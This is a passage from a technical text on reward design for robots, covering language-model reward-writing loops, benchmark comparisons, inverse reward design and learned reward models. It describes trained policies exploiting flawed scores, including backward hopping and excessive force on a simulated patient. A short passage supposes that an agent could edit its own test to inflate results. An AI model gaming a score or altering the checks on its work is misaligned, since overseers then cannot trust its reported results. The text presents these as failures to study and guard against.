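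The log should include the algorithm, discount factor, rules for ending an episode and training time, since a reward function that works with one set of these may fail with another. Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* recommends similar documentation, called "reward reports", for any system in real use. Before settling on a version of the reward function, the designer can retrain the robot with a different algorithm or discount factor. A sharp drop in the task metric is a sign that the reward function is overfitted to the original training setup.

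The 500 trips that prompted a revision are a poor test of it, because the designer chose the change to fix what went wrong on them. New trips should include situations that the old ones did not. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a method that looks for such situations automatically. It shows the designer surroundings in which the current reward function is likely to encourage the wrong behaviour, during development instead of after it. In a simplified driving task, the method improved the car's behaviour in unseen surroundings more quickly.

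In the 500 trips, the groups always stood halfway along the corridor. The designer now places some after 2 metres and others after 8. Under version 3, pushing past a group at 2 metres gives a higher expected reward if the risk of contact is below 26%, but at 8 metres the limit is 19%. People near the start of the corridor therefore get less protection than people near the end, which nobody intended. The difference comes from the progress points that the robot keeps when a trip ends early, a fault the designer left in version 2. Subtracting those points at every ending would lower the limit to about 17% wherever the group stands, so the designer makes this the only change in version 4.

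## Reward revision by language models

The delivery robot's designer has written four versions of the reward by hand. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code, can also write and revise reward functions. The task suits a language model because reward functions are short pieces of code that a simulator can test without human help.

### The automated loop

Ma and colleagues built the first fully automatic version of the redesign loop in 2023 with *Eureka*, and most later systems follow similar steps:

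1. A program gives the language model a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, which shows what a reward function can measure. It hides any reward function that came with the environment.
2. The model writes several reward functions, usually as weighted sums of named terms.
3. The program checks that each one runs.
4. A learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each.
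5. The program scores the policies and keeps the reward function that produced the best one.
6. It sends the model that code, the score and a summary of how each reward term changed during training.
7. The model writes a new batch of revised versions, and the cycle repeats from step 3.

The summary in step 6 helps the model find weak terms. For example, if a term stays constant throughout training, the policy is not learning to increase it, so the model may rescale or replace it.

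*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of *Eureka* for a simulated arm that has to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions from the same description, and all of them ran. After equal training, the best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst never did, so a system that generated only one reward function could easily have produced a useless one.

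Ma and colleagues requested 16 reward functions per round for five rounds, or 80 training runs per search. On 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, the resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The same score picked the winner of each round and measured the final result, so the experiment shows that the search can raise that score, but not that people would prefer the behaviour.

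*DrEureka* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, prepares policies for real robots. Its prompt also asks for stable, smooth motion. After the reward search, the method measures how far each physical setting, such as friction, can change before the policy fails, and the language model chooses ranges for domain randomisation within those limits. According to Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, DrEureka found that asking for safety in the prompt made the reward functions less open to hacking.

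Such a request does not specify how large the penalty for a contact should be. If the delivery robot's designer asked for "safe driving", the model could fulfill the request with code that subtracts 50 points for touching a person or code that subtracts 200,000. The designer would still have to calculate the indifference point of the code the model returned.

### Sources of feedback

*Eureka* needs a score that a program can compute, but there may be no such score for a task like driving well. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) argue that a designer who could write a good score for this kind of task could probably write a good reward function just as easily.

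Later methods therefore use other kinds of feedback. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a person's comments on a video of the robot. *REvolve* uses people's choices between videos. The Reward Design Agent of Lee and colleagues uses a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text.

| Method | What selects the best reward function | What the language model receives before revising it | Policies trained in one search |
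|---|---|---|---|
| *Eureka* | A benchmark score | The score and statistics on each term | 16 × 5 = 80 |
| *Text2Reward* | Nothing, since each round has one candidate | A person's written comments | 3, with two rounds of comments |
| *REvolve* | People's choices between pairs of videos | Comments that people tick on a form | 16 × 7 = 112 |
| Reward Design Agent | A vision-language model's scores | A written diagnosis of each part of the task | 20 for tabletop tasks, 40 for humanoids |

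#### Written comments

On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the first reward functions in *Text2Reward*, written before anyone gave feedback, trained policies about as well as expert-written ones, or better. On a door-opening task, the expert's reward includes a last stage in which the robot steadies the door. The language model omitted that stage, which made the policy learn faster. This is an improvement only if nobody needs the door to stay still.

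Comments help a language model revise a reward function when the instruction is ambiguous or the first attempt fails. A simulated four-legged robot told to lie down did so upside down. After a one-sentence correction, the model rewrote the reward, and the robot lay down as intended under the new policy. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the first attempt had drawn on an expert's reward for a related task. Comments helped less without that example.

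The person who comments sees only the video and the learning curve, so in principle anybody could do it. But the researchers wrote the comments themselves, so the experiments do not show how well the method works with people who know nothing about reward functions. The stacking results also come from only three samples.

#### Human preferences

In *REvolve*, ten people each compare 20 pairs of videos per round, for a total of 1,400 comparisons over seven rounds. A chess-style Elo rating turns their choices into a score for each policy. The method keeps a population of reward functions instead of only the best one. GPT-4 either changes one term of an existing function or combines the best terms of two, and the new function survives if its score is at least the average of its group.

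Hazra and colleagues then asked new evaluators to compare the final policies for a simulated car:

| Driver | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Human | 1586 |
| *REvolve* with human feedback | 1575 |
| *REvolve* with an automatic score | 1529 |
| *Eureka* with human feedback | 1499 |
| *Eureka* with an automatic score | 1411 |
| Policy trained on an expert's reward | 1397 |

Under the usual Elo formula, the 46-point gap between the two versions of *REvolve* means that people would prefer the one with human feedback about 57% of the time. The 76-point gap between *REvolve* and *Eureka*, both with human feedback, corresponds to about 61%. Each search ran only twice, so chance could account for part of these gaps. Improvement levelled off by the fifth round.

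A car rated close to a human driver can still drive much worse than the human in other conditions. When the researchers retrained a car in heavier traffic with the best reward function, it lasted 135 steps on average, while the human driver completed all 1,000.

#### A model that watches the robot

The Reward Design Agent splits the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward term for each. After training, a vision-language model (GPT-5) uses videos of every policy to score it on each subtask from 0 to 1, with an explanation for each score. The system keeps the policy with the highest average score, then revises both the list of subtasks and the reward code.

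Lee and colleagues follow this through for a simulated humanoid that has to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. In one round, the robot leaned its torso against the box and pushed it that way. A success rate would not have revealed this, because the box moved towards the target. The model gave the subtask of placing both hands on the box 0.5 and noted that the hands made only weak contact. It then multiplied the reward for moving the box by a new factor:

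contact of both hands = the smaller of (left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

If either hand leaves the box, the factor is zero and the robot gets no reward for pushing. Over the rounds, the policy's alignment score, which measures how well its behaviour fits the instruction, rose from 0.30 to 0.68. Its success rate was already 1.0 early in the search. On the same task, *Eureka* produced a policy that threw the package and had an alignment score of 0.28.

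Across four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent had an average alignment of 0.70 and *Eureka* had 0.47, although *Eureka* had a slightly higher success rate. On 12 tabletop tasks, their alignments were much closer, at 0.95 and 0.87. A test on one task of each kind suggests that video analysis accounts for most of the difference. Adding it to *Eureka* with a warm start raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Then splitting the task into subtasks raised alignment only to 0.84, but it raised success from 0.83 to 1.0.

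These alignment scores come from another language model, GPT-4.1, rather than from people. GPT-4.1 may score a policy highly because of the same error that led GPT-5 to judge it correct during the search.

### User-specified behaviour

Some requests concern how a robot moves more than what it achieves. In a trot, for example, diagonally opposite legs move together. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, describe how a four-legged robot told to trot might pull itself along with its front legs and drag the back ones. It would still earn a high reward for moving forward.

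The system stores every reward function it has tried, together with the policy, the measurements and a video model's description of the behaviour. One language model proposes a change, a second criticises it, and a third chooses which earlier reward to revise and how. The search can therefore return to a partial success if later changes make the results worse.

In tests on three unusual gaits, the average accuracy of the leg movements was 51% with the full system. It fell to 11% without the stored history and to 2% without both the history and the videos. The researchers did not test the system with the history but without the videos.

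A panel of three other video models rated *ROOT*'s final behaviour on seven tasks at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the strongest earlier method. Human evaluators showed a weaker preference on the same three gaits, choosing *ROOT* over the earlier methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, excluding ties, so its advantage on at least one gait was very small.

The panel of video models also made a serious mistake when it gave the trot from an earlier method, LAPP, 3.94 out of 5, although the accuracy computed from the simulator's records was 0.0%. That accuracy multiplies scores for survival, speed, leg coordination and smoothness, so a complete failure in any one of them makes it zero. In its own search, *ROOT* reduces the risk of such mistakes by telling the proposing model to rely on the measurements when they conflict with the description of a video.

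Sadikoglu and colleagues also ran the trot on a real Unitree Go2. Over seven or eight trials per controller, the trot's stepping rhythm was more regular than that of the manufacturer's controller or a policy trained on a hand-written reward. The manufacturer's controller kept the diagonal legs more closely synchronized.

### Comparing the methods under equal conditions

Each of these papers used its own tasks, language model and amount of training, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, introduced the BIRD benchmark to address this. It implements 14 published methods as different settings of a single program, and uses 21 simulated tasks to compare six of them: *Eureka*, *REvolve*, the Reward Design Agent, RF-Agent, R* and CARD.

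The tasks come from four collections. Meta-World has a robot arm that moves objects, MuJoCo has simple running, hopping and reaching robots, Assistax has an arm that helps a patient, and HumanoidBench has a humanoid that walks and crawls. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions. Every method except CARD trained 40 policies, from eight reward functions in each of five rounds.

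*REvolve* had the best results on every collection except HumanoidBench, where the Reward Design Agent beat it. No other method was consistently better than the rest by more than the margin of error. BIRD uses the automatic version of *REvolve*, which ranks policies by the reward function that came with each environment. *REvolve*'s lead therefore supports keeping a population of reward functions, but does not test the value of human preferences.

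#### More rounds and more candidates

Further rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because most of the reward functions are weighted sums and the model mainly adjusts the weights in later rounds instead of trying a new structure.

The benchmark also compared writing many reward functions at once with revising a few repeatedly. With 16 reward functions in total, how they were divided among rounds made no difference on seven of ten Meta-World tasks. A single round seemed to do better on one of the seven, pushing an object, but the difference was within the variation between runs. On the three harder tasks, writing all 16 in a single round gave the worst result, so feedback helped there. CARD trained only one reward function per round and used about a tenth as much simulated experience as the other methods. It scored worse than they did, but by less than the difference in training would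 suggest.

#### Thirty design choices

In its test of 30 design choices, *A Bird's-Eye View* switched each one on separately, with five runs per task. Only these four clearly helped:

- **Best checkpoint:** keep the policy from the point in training where its return was highest, not the policy from the end.
- **Summarised feedback:** give the language model a summary of the evaluation instead of the raw details.
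- **Task success:** rank the reward functions by how often their policies complete the task.
- **Recent history:** show the model the last four turns of its conversation.

Several plausible features showed no clear benefit, including giving the language model tips on reward design, the environment's source code and separate feedback on each reward term. Results varied a lot between tasks, so some of these may help in particular cases. But a designer should not assume that a feature improves the search just because it sounds sensible or helped in one paper.

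#### Two simple recipes

The researchers tested 24 configurations of the Reward Design Agent on four Meta-World tasks to see whether simple changes could together improve it. The resulting recipe, ERA-U, adds five changes. The language model describes its idea before writing the code, the video model gives finer scores and also receives the simulator's measurements, training keeps the best checkpoint, and a new reward function replaces the old one only if it does better. A second recipe, ERA-S, changes only how policies are ranked, using the environment's own reward instead of the video model's evaluation.

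ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second over all 21 tasks, and both kept their places when the researchers excluded every task used during development. ERA-S was clearly ahead of *REvolve*, and ERA-U of the Reward Design Agent. The order of ERA-U and *REvolve* is less certain, because ERA-U is second in the paper's ranking but *REvolve* is placed above it in the text.

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also supports the rule of replacing an old reward function only with a better one. The researchers found that scores in earlier methods swing severely from round to round. They attribute this to rewriting the whole function, which can lose terms that worked. Their method stores each term separately and goes back to the previous set if every new candidate falls too far below the best score so far. On 17 tasks, it outperformed earlier methods by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation.

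All the BIRD results depend on one family of language models. The tasks are also public, so the model's training data may have included their original reward functions.

### Human ratings of the trained robots

*A Bird's-Eye View* also used human ratings to check whether high scores meant good behaviour. Two raters watched 257 clips and rated each out of five for completion (whether the robot achieved the task). They also rated most clips for naturalness (whether the robot did the task in the way they expected). This table compares the completion ratings with the benchmark score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings and the scores rank the clips in the same order.

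| Collection | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

The two low correlations seem to have different causes. On Assistax, the raters were too generous because the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, and from the camera's distance they often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the right place. On HumanoidBench, the score was too high because it rewards a robot for staying upright and moving forward even if it does not walk.

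Of the 67 policies for humanoid walking and crawling, 9 earned more than 75% of the environment's own reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. In the example clips, the robots flail their limbs. The researchers wrote two policies by hand to check whether the learning algorithm was to blame. One hops while facing backwards, and the other rocks in place. Both earned a comparable reward, so the problem is in the environment's reward function.

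In the most alarming case, a policy that learned to scratch a simulated patient's itch also earned at least 75% of the available reward. At one point, however, it pressed the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reward already included terms for contact force, which shows that a reward can measure an outcome without giving it enough weight. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward based on human preferences, and that low score could have been a warning.

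#### Limits of the ratings

Both raters co-wrote the paper. They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the study's purpose and were familiar with the tasks. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion, based on only 24 clips, and 0.54 for naturalness, based on only 17. The ratings are therefore weak evidence for fine distinctions between policies. The finding about the humanoids is stronger, because 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible and the raters were highly confident in every one.

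The vision-language model was least reliable when rating the best policies. People's completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average at every level of performance. The model's ratings differed by about 0.42 on high-scoring policies, nearly twice as much as on weaker ones. A search that relies on such ratings therefore gets less accurate feedback as its policies improve.

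### Faults in the reward code

Language models also make mistakes in the code. Wang and colleagues looked for recurring faults in reward functions written for small grid puzzles. In one function, the model added 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and opened the door to reach its goal in only about 5% of attempts. In other cases, the model used the wrong number for an action or tried to use information that the environment did not provide. These faults disappeared when the prompt fully described the interface.

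Generated code can also undo its own penalties by clipping the reward. One of the example reward functions in *REvolve* subtracts 100 for a collision, with a comment that the penalty should be heavy. A few lines later, the code limits the total reward for each step to between −1 and 1, so a collision can lower that step's reward by at most 2 points. A reader who checked only the penalty line would overestimate how strongly the function discourages the car from crashing.

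Wang and colleagues also tested what kind of feedback helps the model repair its code. They compared success rates on two puzzles:

| What the language model received | Key and door | Corridor with a key |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback (one attempt) | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Training results | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Training results and a list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, with warnings about faults in this run | 97.6% | 86.7% |

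Giving the language model only training results did not reliably help it revise the reward. Most of the gain came with the fixed list of common faults, and the further gain from specific warnings was small enough that it could have been due to chance. In a stricter test, the models received the same list and a full description of the interface before their first attempt. Across three language models and two puzzles, none of the six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from revision. Making four attempts and selecting among them was also competitive with revision for the same amount of training.

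The tasks were mostly grid puzzles, so the percentages may not carry over to robots. A designer can still apply the main lesson with little effort by listing known faults in the first prompt, such as rewards that accumulate at every step, rewards that are kept even when the episode ends in failure, and clipping.

### A wider search and a flawed score

Automated reward design can produce better policies than hand-written rewards. On the four humanoid tasks that Lee and colleagues tested, policies trained on the benchmark's hand-written rewards succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 42% for policies trained on rewards from the Reward Design Agent. On two of their tasks, trying eight reward functions per round instead of one increased the average success rate from 0.20 to 1.0. A person who revises by hand rarely has time for 40 training runs, and the experts in Booth and colleagues' study overfitted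 their rewards after trying about four reward functions.

The main resource these methods use is computing time. In the BIRD experiments, one search on HumanoidBench took about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys approaches that need less computing time, such as EvoNav, which screens reward functions with rules and short training runs. This screening works only if the short runs rank the candidates in roughly the right order.

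The case against automation is that a search for high-scoring policies finds bad policies that were scored too high by mistake as well as good ones. Suppose a judge mistakenly gives full marks to 2% of bad policies, and its mistakes are independent. Among 40 bad policies, the chance that at least one gets full marks is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Among 80, it is about 80%. When that happens, the search will select a bad policy unless a good one scores as high.

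*A Bird's-Eye View* predicts that stronger search methods will widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective. The paper does not test this prediction, and the Reward Design Agent's package example shows that a search can also narrow such a gap if its feedback measures the right thing. People wrote the walking score that rewards hopping backwards, but automation gives such a flaw more chances to affect the result and gives people fewer chances to notice it.

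Researchers still need to watch some of the videos. In the BIRD study, a video model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers discovered this only when they watched the clips themselves. They also found incorrect task descriptions. Qin and colleagues describe a partial safeguard in which one model reports what moved in a video without seeing the instruction, and another compares that report with the task. Withholding the instruction makes the first model less likely to report movement that the instruction describes but the video doesn't show.

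They also recommend letting a program revise rewards and experiments while the measurements used to evaluate them stay fixed. Fixed measurements matter more as programs take over other parts of training. In the development of Nvidia's GR00T 2, an agent revised the learning algorithm itself for about 35 days and raised the success rate on familiar tasks by 10 percentage points. If such an agent could also edit the test, a higher score might only mean that the test had become easier.

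A fixed metric can still lead to the wrong choice of reward function. If the delivery robot's designer had let a language model revise the reward using the original task metric, the program would have kept version 2, which squeezes past people, because it delivered 470 of 500 parcels on time and without contact (94%). It would have discarded version 3, which delivered 432 of 500 (86%). Suppose instead that one contact counts as much as w late parcels. Over those 500 trips, version 2 had 24 contacts and 6 late parcels, for a penalty of 24w + 6. Version 3 had 4 contacts and 64 late parcels, for a penalty of 4w + 64. The program then chooses version 3 only if w is greater than 2.9.

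The designer should also keep at least one measurement, such as the greatest contact force, out of the search. If the winning policy does badly on that measurement, the designer has a reason to distrust its score.

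## Inferring the intended reward from the designer's choices and corrections

Raising the delivery robot's contact penalty from 5 to 50 stopped it from squeezing past groups, but a penalty of 40 or 5,000 would have done the same. A robot that takes the latest reward function literally treats 50 as exact everywhere. It could instead infer what the designer probably wanted, given that this reward function led to acceptable behaviour in the places where the designer tried it.

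### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this idea into a calculation. Let w be the weights the designer intends, w̃ the weights the designer writes down, and M the surroundings in which the designer tests the robot. They assume that

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β × E[R(τ; w)]), where τ is a trajectory of a robot that follows w̃ in M

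A designer who wants w is more likely to write w̃ if the resulting robot does well in M, judged by w. The number β is the designer's assumed skill. At 0 the designer picks weights at random, and mistakes become rarer as β grows. Bayes' rule then runs the inference backwards:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M) × P(w)

where P(w) is how likely w seemed beforehand.

This takes a lot of computation. To turn the first expression into a probability, the system has to compare w̃ with every other reward function the designer could have written, and plan the robot's behaviour under each one. One of the paper's shortcuts treats the written reward as a set of demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave under w̃ in M, then learns as if the designer had shown it that behaviour β times.

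### Lava that never appeared in training

In an invented example, a robot has to cross a yard where each square of dirt costs 1 point. On the training map it can cross 4 squares of grass or go round over 8 squares of dirt. The designer could write one of two reward functions, one for each route, and writes the one that sends the robot round. With β = 1, the probability of that choice depends on what the designer thinks of grass:

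| Intended cost of grass | Crossing the grass | Going round | Probability of writing the reward for going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per square | −12 | −8 | 98% |
| 1 per square | −4 | −8 | 2% |

If both costs seemed equally likely at first, the robot can now be 98% sure that grass costs 3.

The training map had no lava, so the designer would have written the same reward whatever lava was worth. The robot has learned nothing about it. Suppose it started with three equally likely values per square, and now meets a map where the short route crosses 2 squares of dirt and 2 of lava:

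| Intended value of lava | Short route | Long route, 8 squares of dirt |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 8 | −8 |
| 0 | −2 | −8 |
| −5 | −12 | −8 |
| Average | −2 | −8 |
| Worst case | −12 | −8 |

The written reward has no term for lava, which amounts to giving lava a value of 0, so a robot that follows the reward literally drives through it. A robot that averages over the three values also drives through it. A cautious planner compares the worst cases and goes around the lava.

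Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on random grid maps with simulated designers. Robots that combined the inference with worst-case planning entered lava less often than robots that maximized the reward as written. This held even when the robot received 50 raw numbers for each square instead of a terrain label, and the designer had fitted the reward only to samples of grass, dirt and target. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as one of these three known terrains, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

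Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because shifting a feature's zero point can change which route looks safer. The average behaviour in training was the best reference point in the paper's comparison.

### Effect on the redesign loop

The delivery robot's contact penalty can be read in the same way. At the blocked spot, squeezing through led to contact 30% of the time, so waiting is better for any penalty above 35. If the designer checked only this situation, the 50 points in version 3 are evidence that the intended penalty is above 35, but don't favour 50 over 5,000. The difference matters where the risk is lower. Pushing past a group halfway along the corridor is worthwhile at contact risks of up to 23% with a penalty of 50, but only up to 0.3% with a penalty of 5,000.

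In the ordinary redesign loop, each new version of the reward function replaces the old one. But a system that infers the intended reward keeps every version the designer accepted, along with the environment in which the designer accepted it, and uses each one to narrow the range of plausible intentions.

#### One reward per environment

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used this to make the designer's work easier. Normally, a change that corrects the robot in one environment may spoil its behaviour in another. In their method, the designer writes a separate reward function for each environment and never has to reconcile them. The system multiplies the evidence:

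P(w | all written rewards) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w, Mₙ)

The robot then plans with the average of the plausible weights.

In two user studies, people used sliders to set reward weights, once for each environment and once for all environments together. Thirty people set weights for five grid maps. Another 60 did so for a simulated seven-joint arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person, with four weights for its distance from the vase, the table and the person's head and torso. Averaged over both studies, designing weights separately took 51.4% less time. It also led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, where regret is the reward the robot loses by not behaving in the best possible way.

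Part of this advantage could have come from the inference alone, so Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the rewards that people had designed for all environments together. Designing a reward separately for each environment still did better.

In further studies on grid maps, the method clearly helped when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two, the trade-off was easy with or without it, and with all five, each map was as hard as the whole problem. The time saved was significant with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine.

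The researchers showed participants the target path, and the participants adjusted the sliders until the robot followed it, so they did not have to decide what they wanted. The studies therefore show that people can reproduce a known behaviour faster when they split the work into pieces, but a designer may not know the right behaviour in advance.

#### Questions chosen by the system

Even careful tuning of the reward leaves some of the designer's intentions hidden. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) give the example of a program that buys airline tickets. Its user wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She penalises price, sees the program choose a flight with a stop, adds a penalty for stops, and gets the $7 nonstop flight she wanted. She adds no penalty for overnight flights because the program has not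 yet wrongly chosen one, so it later books an overnight flight she doesn't want.

The remedy is to ask her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One leads to an overnight flight for $6 and the other to a daytime flight for $8. Neither is the flight she wants, but choosing the second shows that she would pay more to avoid flying at night. The system asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. It can also fix most of the weights and ask her to set only one or a few.

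In tests, after as few as five answers, small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, even when the questions were chosen at random. Well-chosen questions did better still. All the answers came from simulated users, whose errors were exactly the kind the system assumed.

#### Environments chosen by the system

He and Dragan's assisted reward design plans the process of revising a reward. It models the designer as revising the reward after seeing each new environment, so it proposes the environment that should prompt the most informative revision.

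They tested it with 14 robotics experts from their institution, who designed rewards for a simulated car changing lanes over four rounds. The new environments came from the system, from a random draw, or from a ranking by how close the other cars and obstacles were. They counted seven kinds of violation, such as collisions and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the system's proposals led to the fewest violations in new environments.

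Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other cars. In others, it narrowly missed an obstacle without committing any of the seven violations, so a search for violations would not have found these environments.

The method does not yet suit robots that learn by trial and error, because it has to plan a behaviour for every plausible reward in every candidate environment. With 100 rewards and 50 environments, that makes 5,000 plans. If each were an 11-minute training run, a single proposal would take 38 days. He and Dragan avoided this delay by using a simple car model and a fast planner, and they call combining the method with reinforcement learning an open question.

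### Physical corrections

People who use a robot can supply evidence about the intended reward without writing code. If an arm carries a mug of coffee too high above the table, somebody may push it down. Most controllers treat the push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its old path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, instead treat the push as evidence about the reward.

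They assume that the person has a weighted sum of features in mind, minus a cost for the person's own effort. Since pushing takes effort, a push suggests that the planned path was worse than the person would accept. The robot works out the path that the push points towards and changes its weights by

α × [features of the pushed path − features of the planned path]

where α sets how far one push moves them. The robot then replans the rest of the task. Because it has changed a reward and not just a path, it will also move closer to a second table that nobody has pushed it towards.

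A push is imprecise, though. Someone who pushes the arm down may also tilt the mug, and the robot would learn that tilting is good. The paper's remedy is to update only one weight, that of the feature the person most likely meant to change. In a user study with a real seven-joint arm, participants taught the arm the task while it was moving, and they preferred it to an arm that didn't learn. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) extends the idea to several pushes, which the robot interprets together and in order.

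### Comparisons of trajectories

People's comparisons of recorded attempts, which the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient uses to check an existing reward function, can also produce a new one. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

If people prefer attempt A to attempt B 88% of the time, the fitted scores differ by 2. Only the difference matters, so a high score does not mean an attempt was acceptable. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that the scores are meaningful only for ranking attempts like those in training.

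The formula measures how consistently people prefer one outcome to another, which is a poor guide to how much better that outcome is. Everybody prefers a late parcel to either a bruise or a broken leg, so these answers alone cannot set the penalties for the two injuries. The designer would have to add questions that involve risk, such as whether people prefer a late parcel to a 1% chance of a broken leg. The fitted reward also reflects people's misperceptions, as with the gripper that only appeared to hold its object.

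### General-purpose reward models

Collecting pushes or comparisons for every new task is slow. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used general-purpose models such as Robometer to evaluate robots on many tasks. Liang and colleagues count 114 such methods.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, had 22 vision-language models rate 2,831 examples of robot attempts from 1 to 5. No model was best on every robot and scene. RoboReward 8B, which they had trained for this task, had the lowest average error, at 0.67 points. Most public robot videos show successes, so they created examples of failure by pairing videos with instructions the robot had not carried out or by cutting videos short. When they trained a smaller version without these examples, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

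They also used the scores to train a real arm on two tasks, with 20 test trials for each result:

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Opened a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

On the first task, training with the person's rewards led to 15 successes and training with RoboReward's led to 10, a difference that chance could explain. Both did far better than no training.

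#### Setbacks and missing views

Newer models still have trouble with attempts that go wrong partway. In November 2026, Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, labeled with what the robot had achieved at each moment. The best evaluators judged finished attempts well. When scoring several attempts at a task, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave the most complete one the highest score in at least three quarters of cases, compared with fewer than half by chance.

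They detected lost progress much less reliably:

| Evaluator | Setbacks it detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown two moments | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 24% | 74% |
| VLAC-Cut | 27% | 28% |
| Robometer | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward 4B | 4% | 21% |

In one video, a robot putting books away knocks the shelf over. Only five of the nine evaluators shown for this example lowered their scores when the shelf fell, and two gave higher final scores than before the fall. Putting an object in the wrong place was particularly hard to detect, because it looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the instruction.

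A common test of these models measures whether scores rise over the course of a successful video. It doesn't reveal the problem, because a score based only on elapsed time would pass perfectly. RoboReward did well on this test but detected the fewest setbacks.

None of the evaluators could report that the camera showed too little to judge. Most of the evaluators that compared two moments reported progress even when the view contained no evidence about the task.

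#### Sloppy and unsafe behaviour

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, compared three reward models' scores with people's ratings of real robots. On picking up and placing objects, the models ranked pairs of attempts as people did 72% to 77% of the time. On tool use, agreement was 52% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. In a separate example, a robot was told to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept raising their scores.

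The proposed cause is a shortage of failures in the training data. Describing common failures in words barely helped one of the models, GVL. Showing it videos of failures raised its accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of a failed attempt raised it by about 10% on the hardest ones.

One objection is that cameras miss important information, such as force. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged the same behaviour accurately without sensing the forces. Their reply is convincing when a lid knocks a bowl, but people, like cameras, can't see how hard a gripper squeezes.

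### Objections and replies

#### Missing features

Every inference method searches a set of possible rewards, which may not include the intended one. Suppose somebody pushes the delivery robot aside because its motor is loud. If its only reward features are progress, arrival and contact, it must attribute the push to one of those, and may infer that people want it to keep farther away. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that tracking uncertainty does not prevent this, because the robot compares the available explanations without considering that they might all be wrong.

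The paper proposes that the robot also measure how well its best explanation fits the push, and learn little from that push if the fit is poor. This limits the damage but does not supply the missing feature. The designer still has to notice that a feature is missing and add it. Assisted reward design allows this by recalculating the evidence from all the earlier rewards.

#### The designer's errors

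Inverse reward design assumes that designers usually write rewards that work where they test them, and that their errors are random. These assumptions fit experts whose rewards work in the layouts they tried but fail in some others. They fit less well if the experts share a misconception, such as scoring each state by how good it seems. A shared misconception biases all their rewards in the same direction, so collecting more rewards makes the system more confident in the wrong answer.

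Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest richer models of systematic error and studies of real designers. The system also needs accurate information about which environments the designer considered. If the log lists a corridor but the designer never watched the videos of it, the robot will treat the designer's silence about that corridor as approval.

#### Excessive caution

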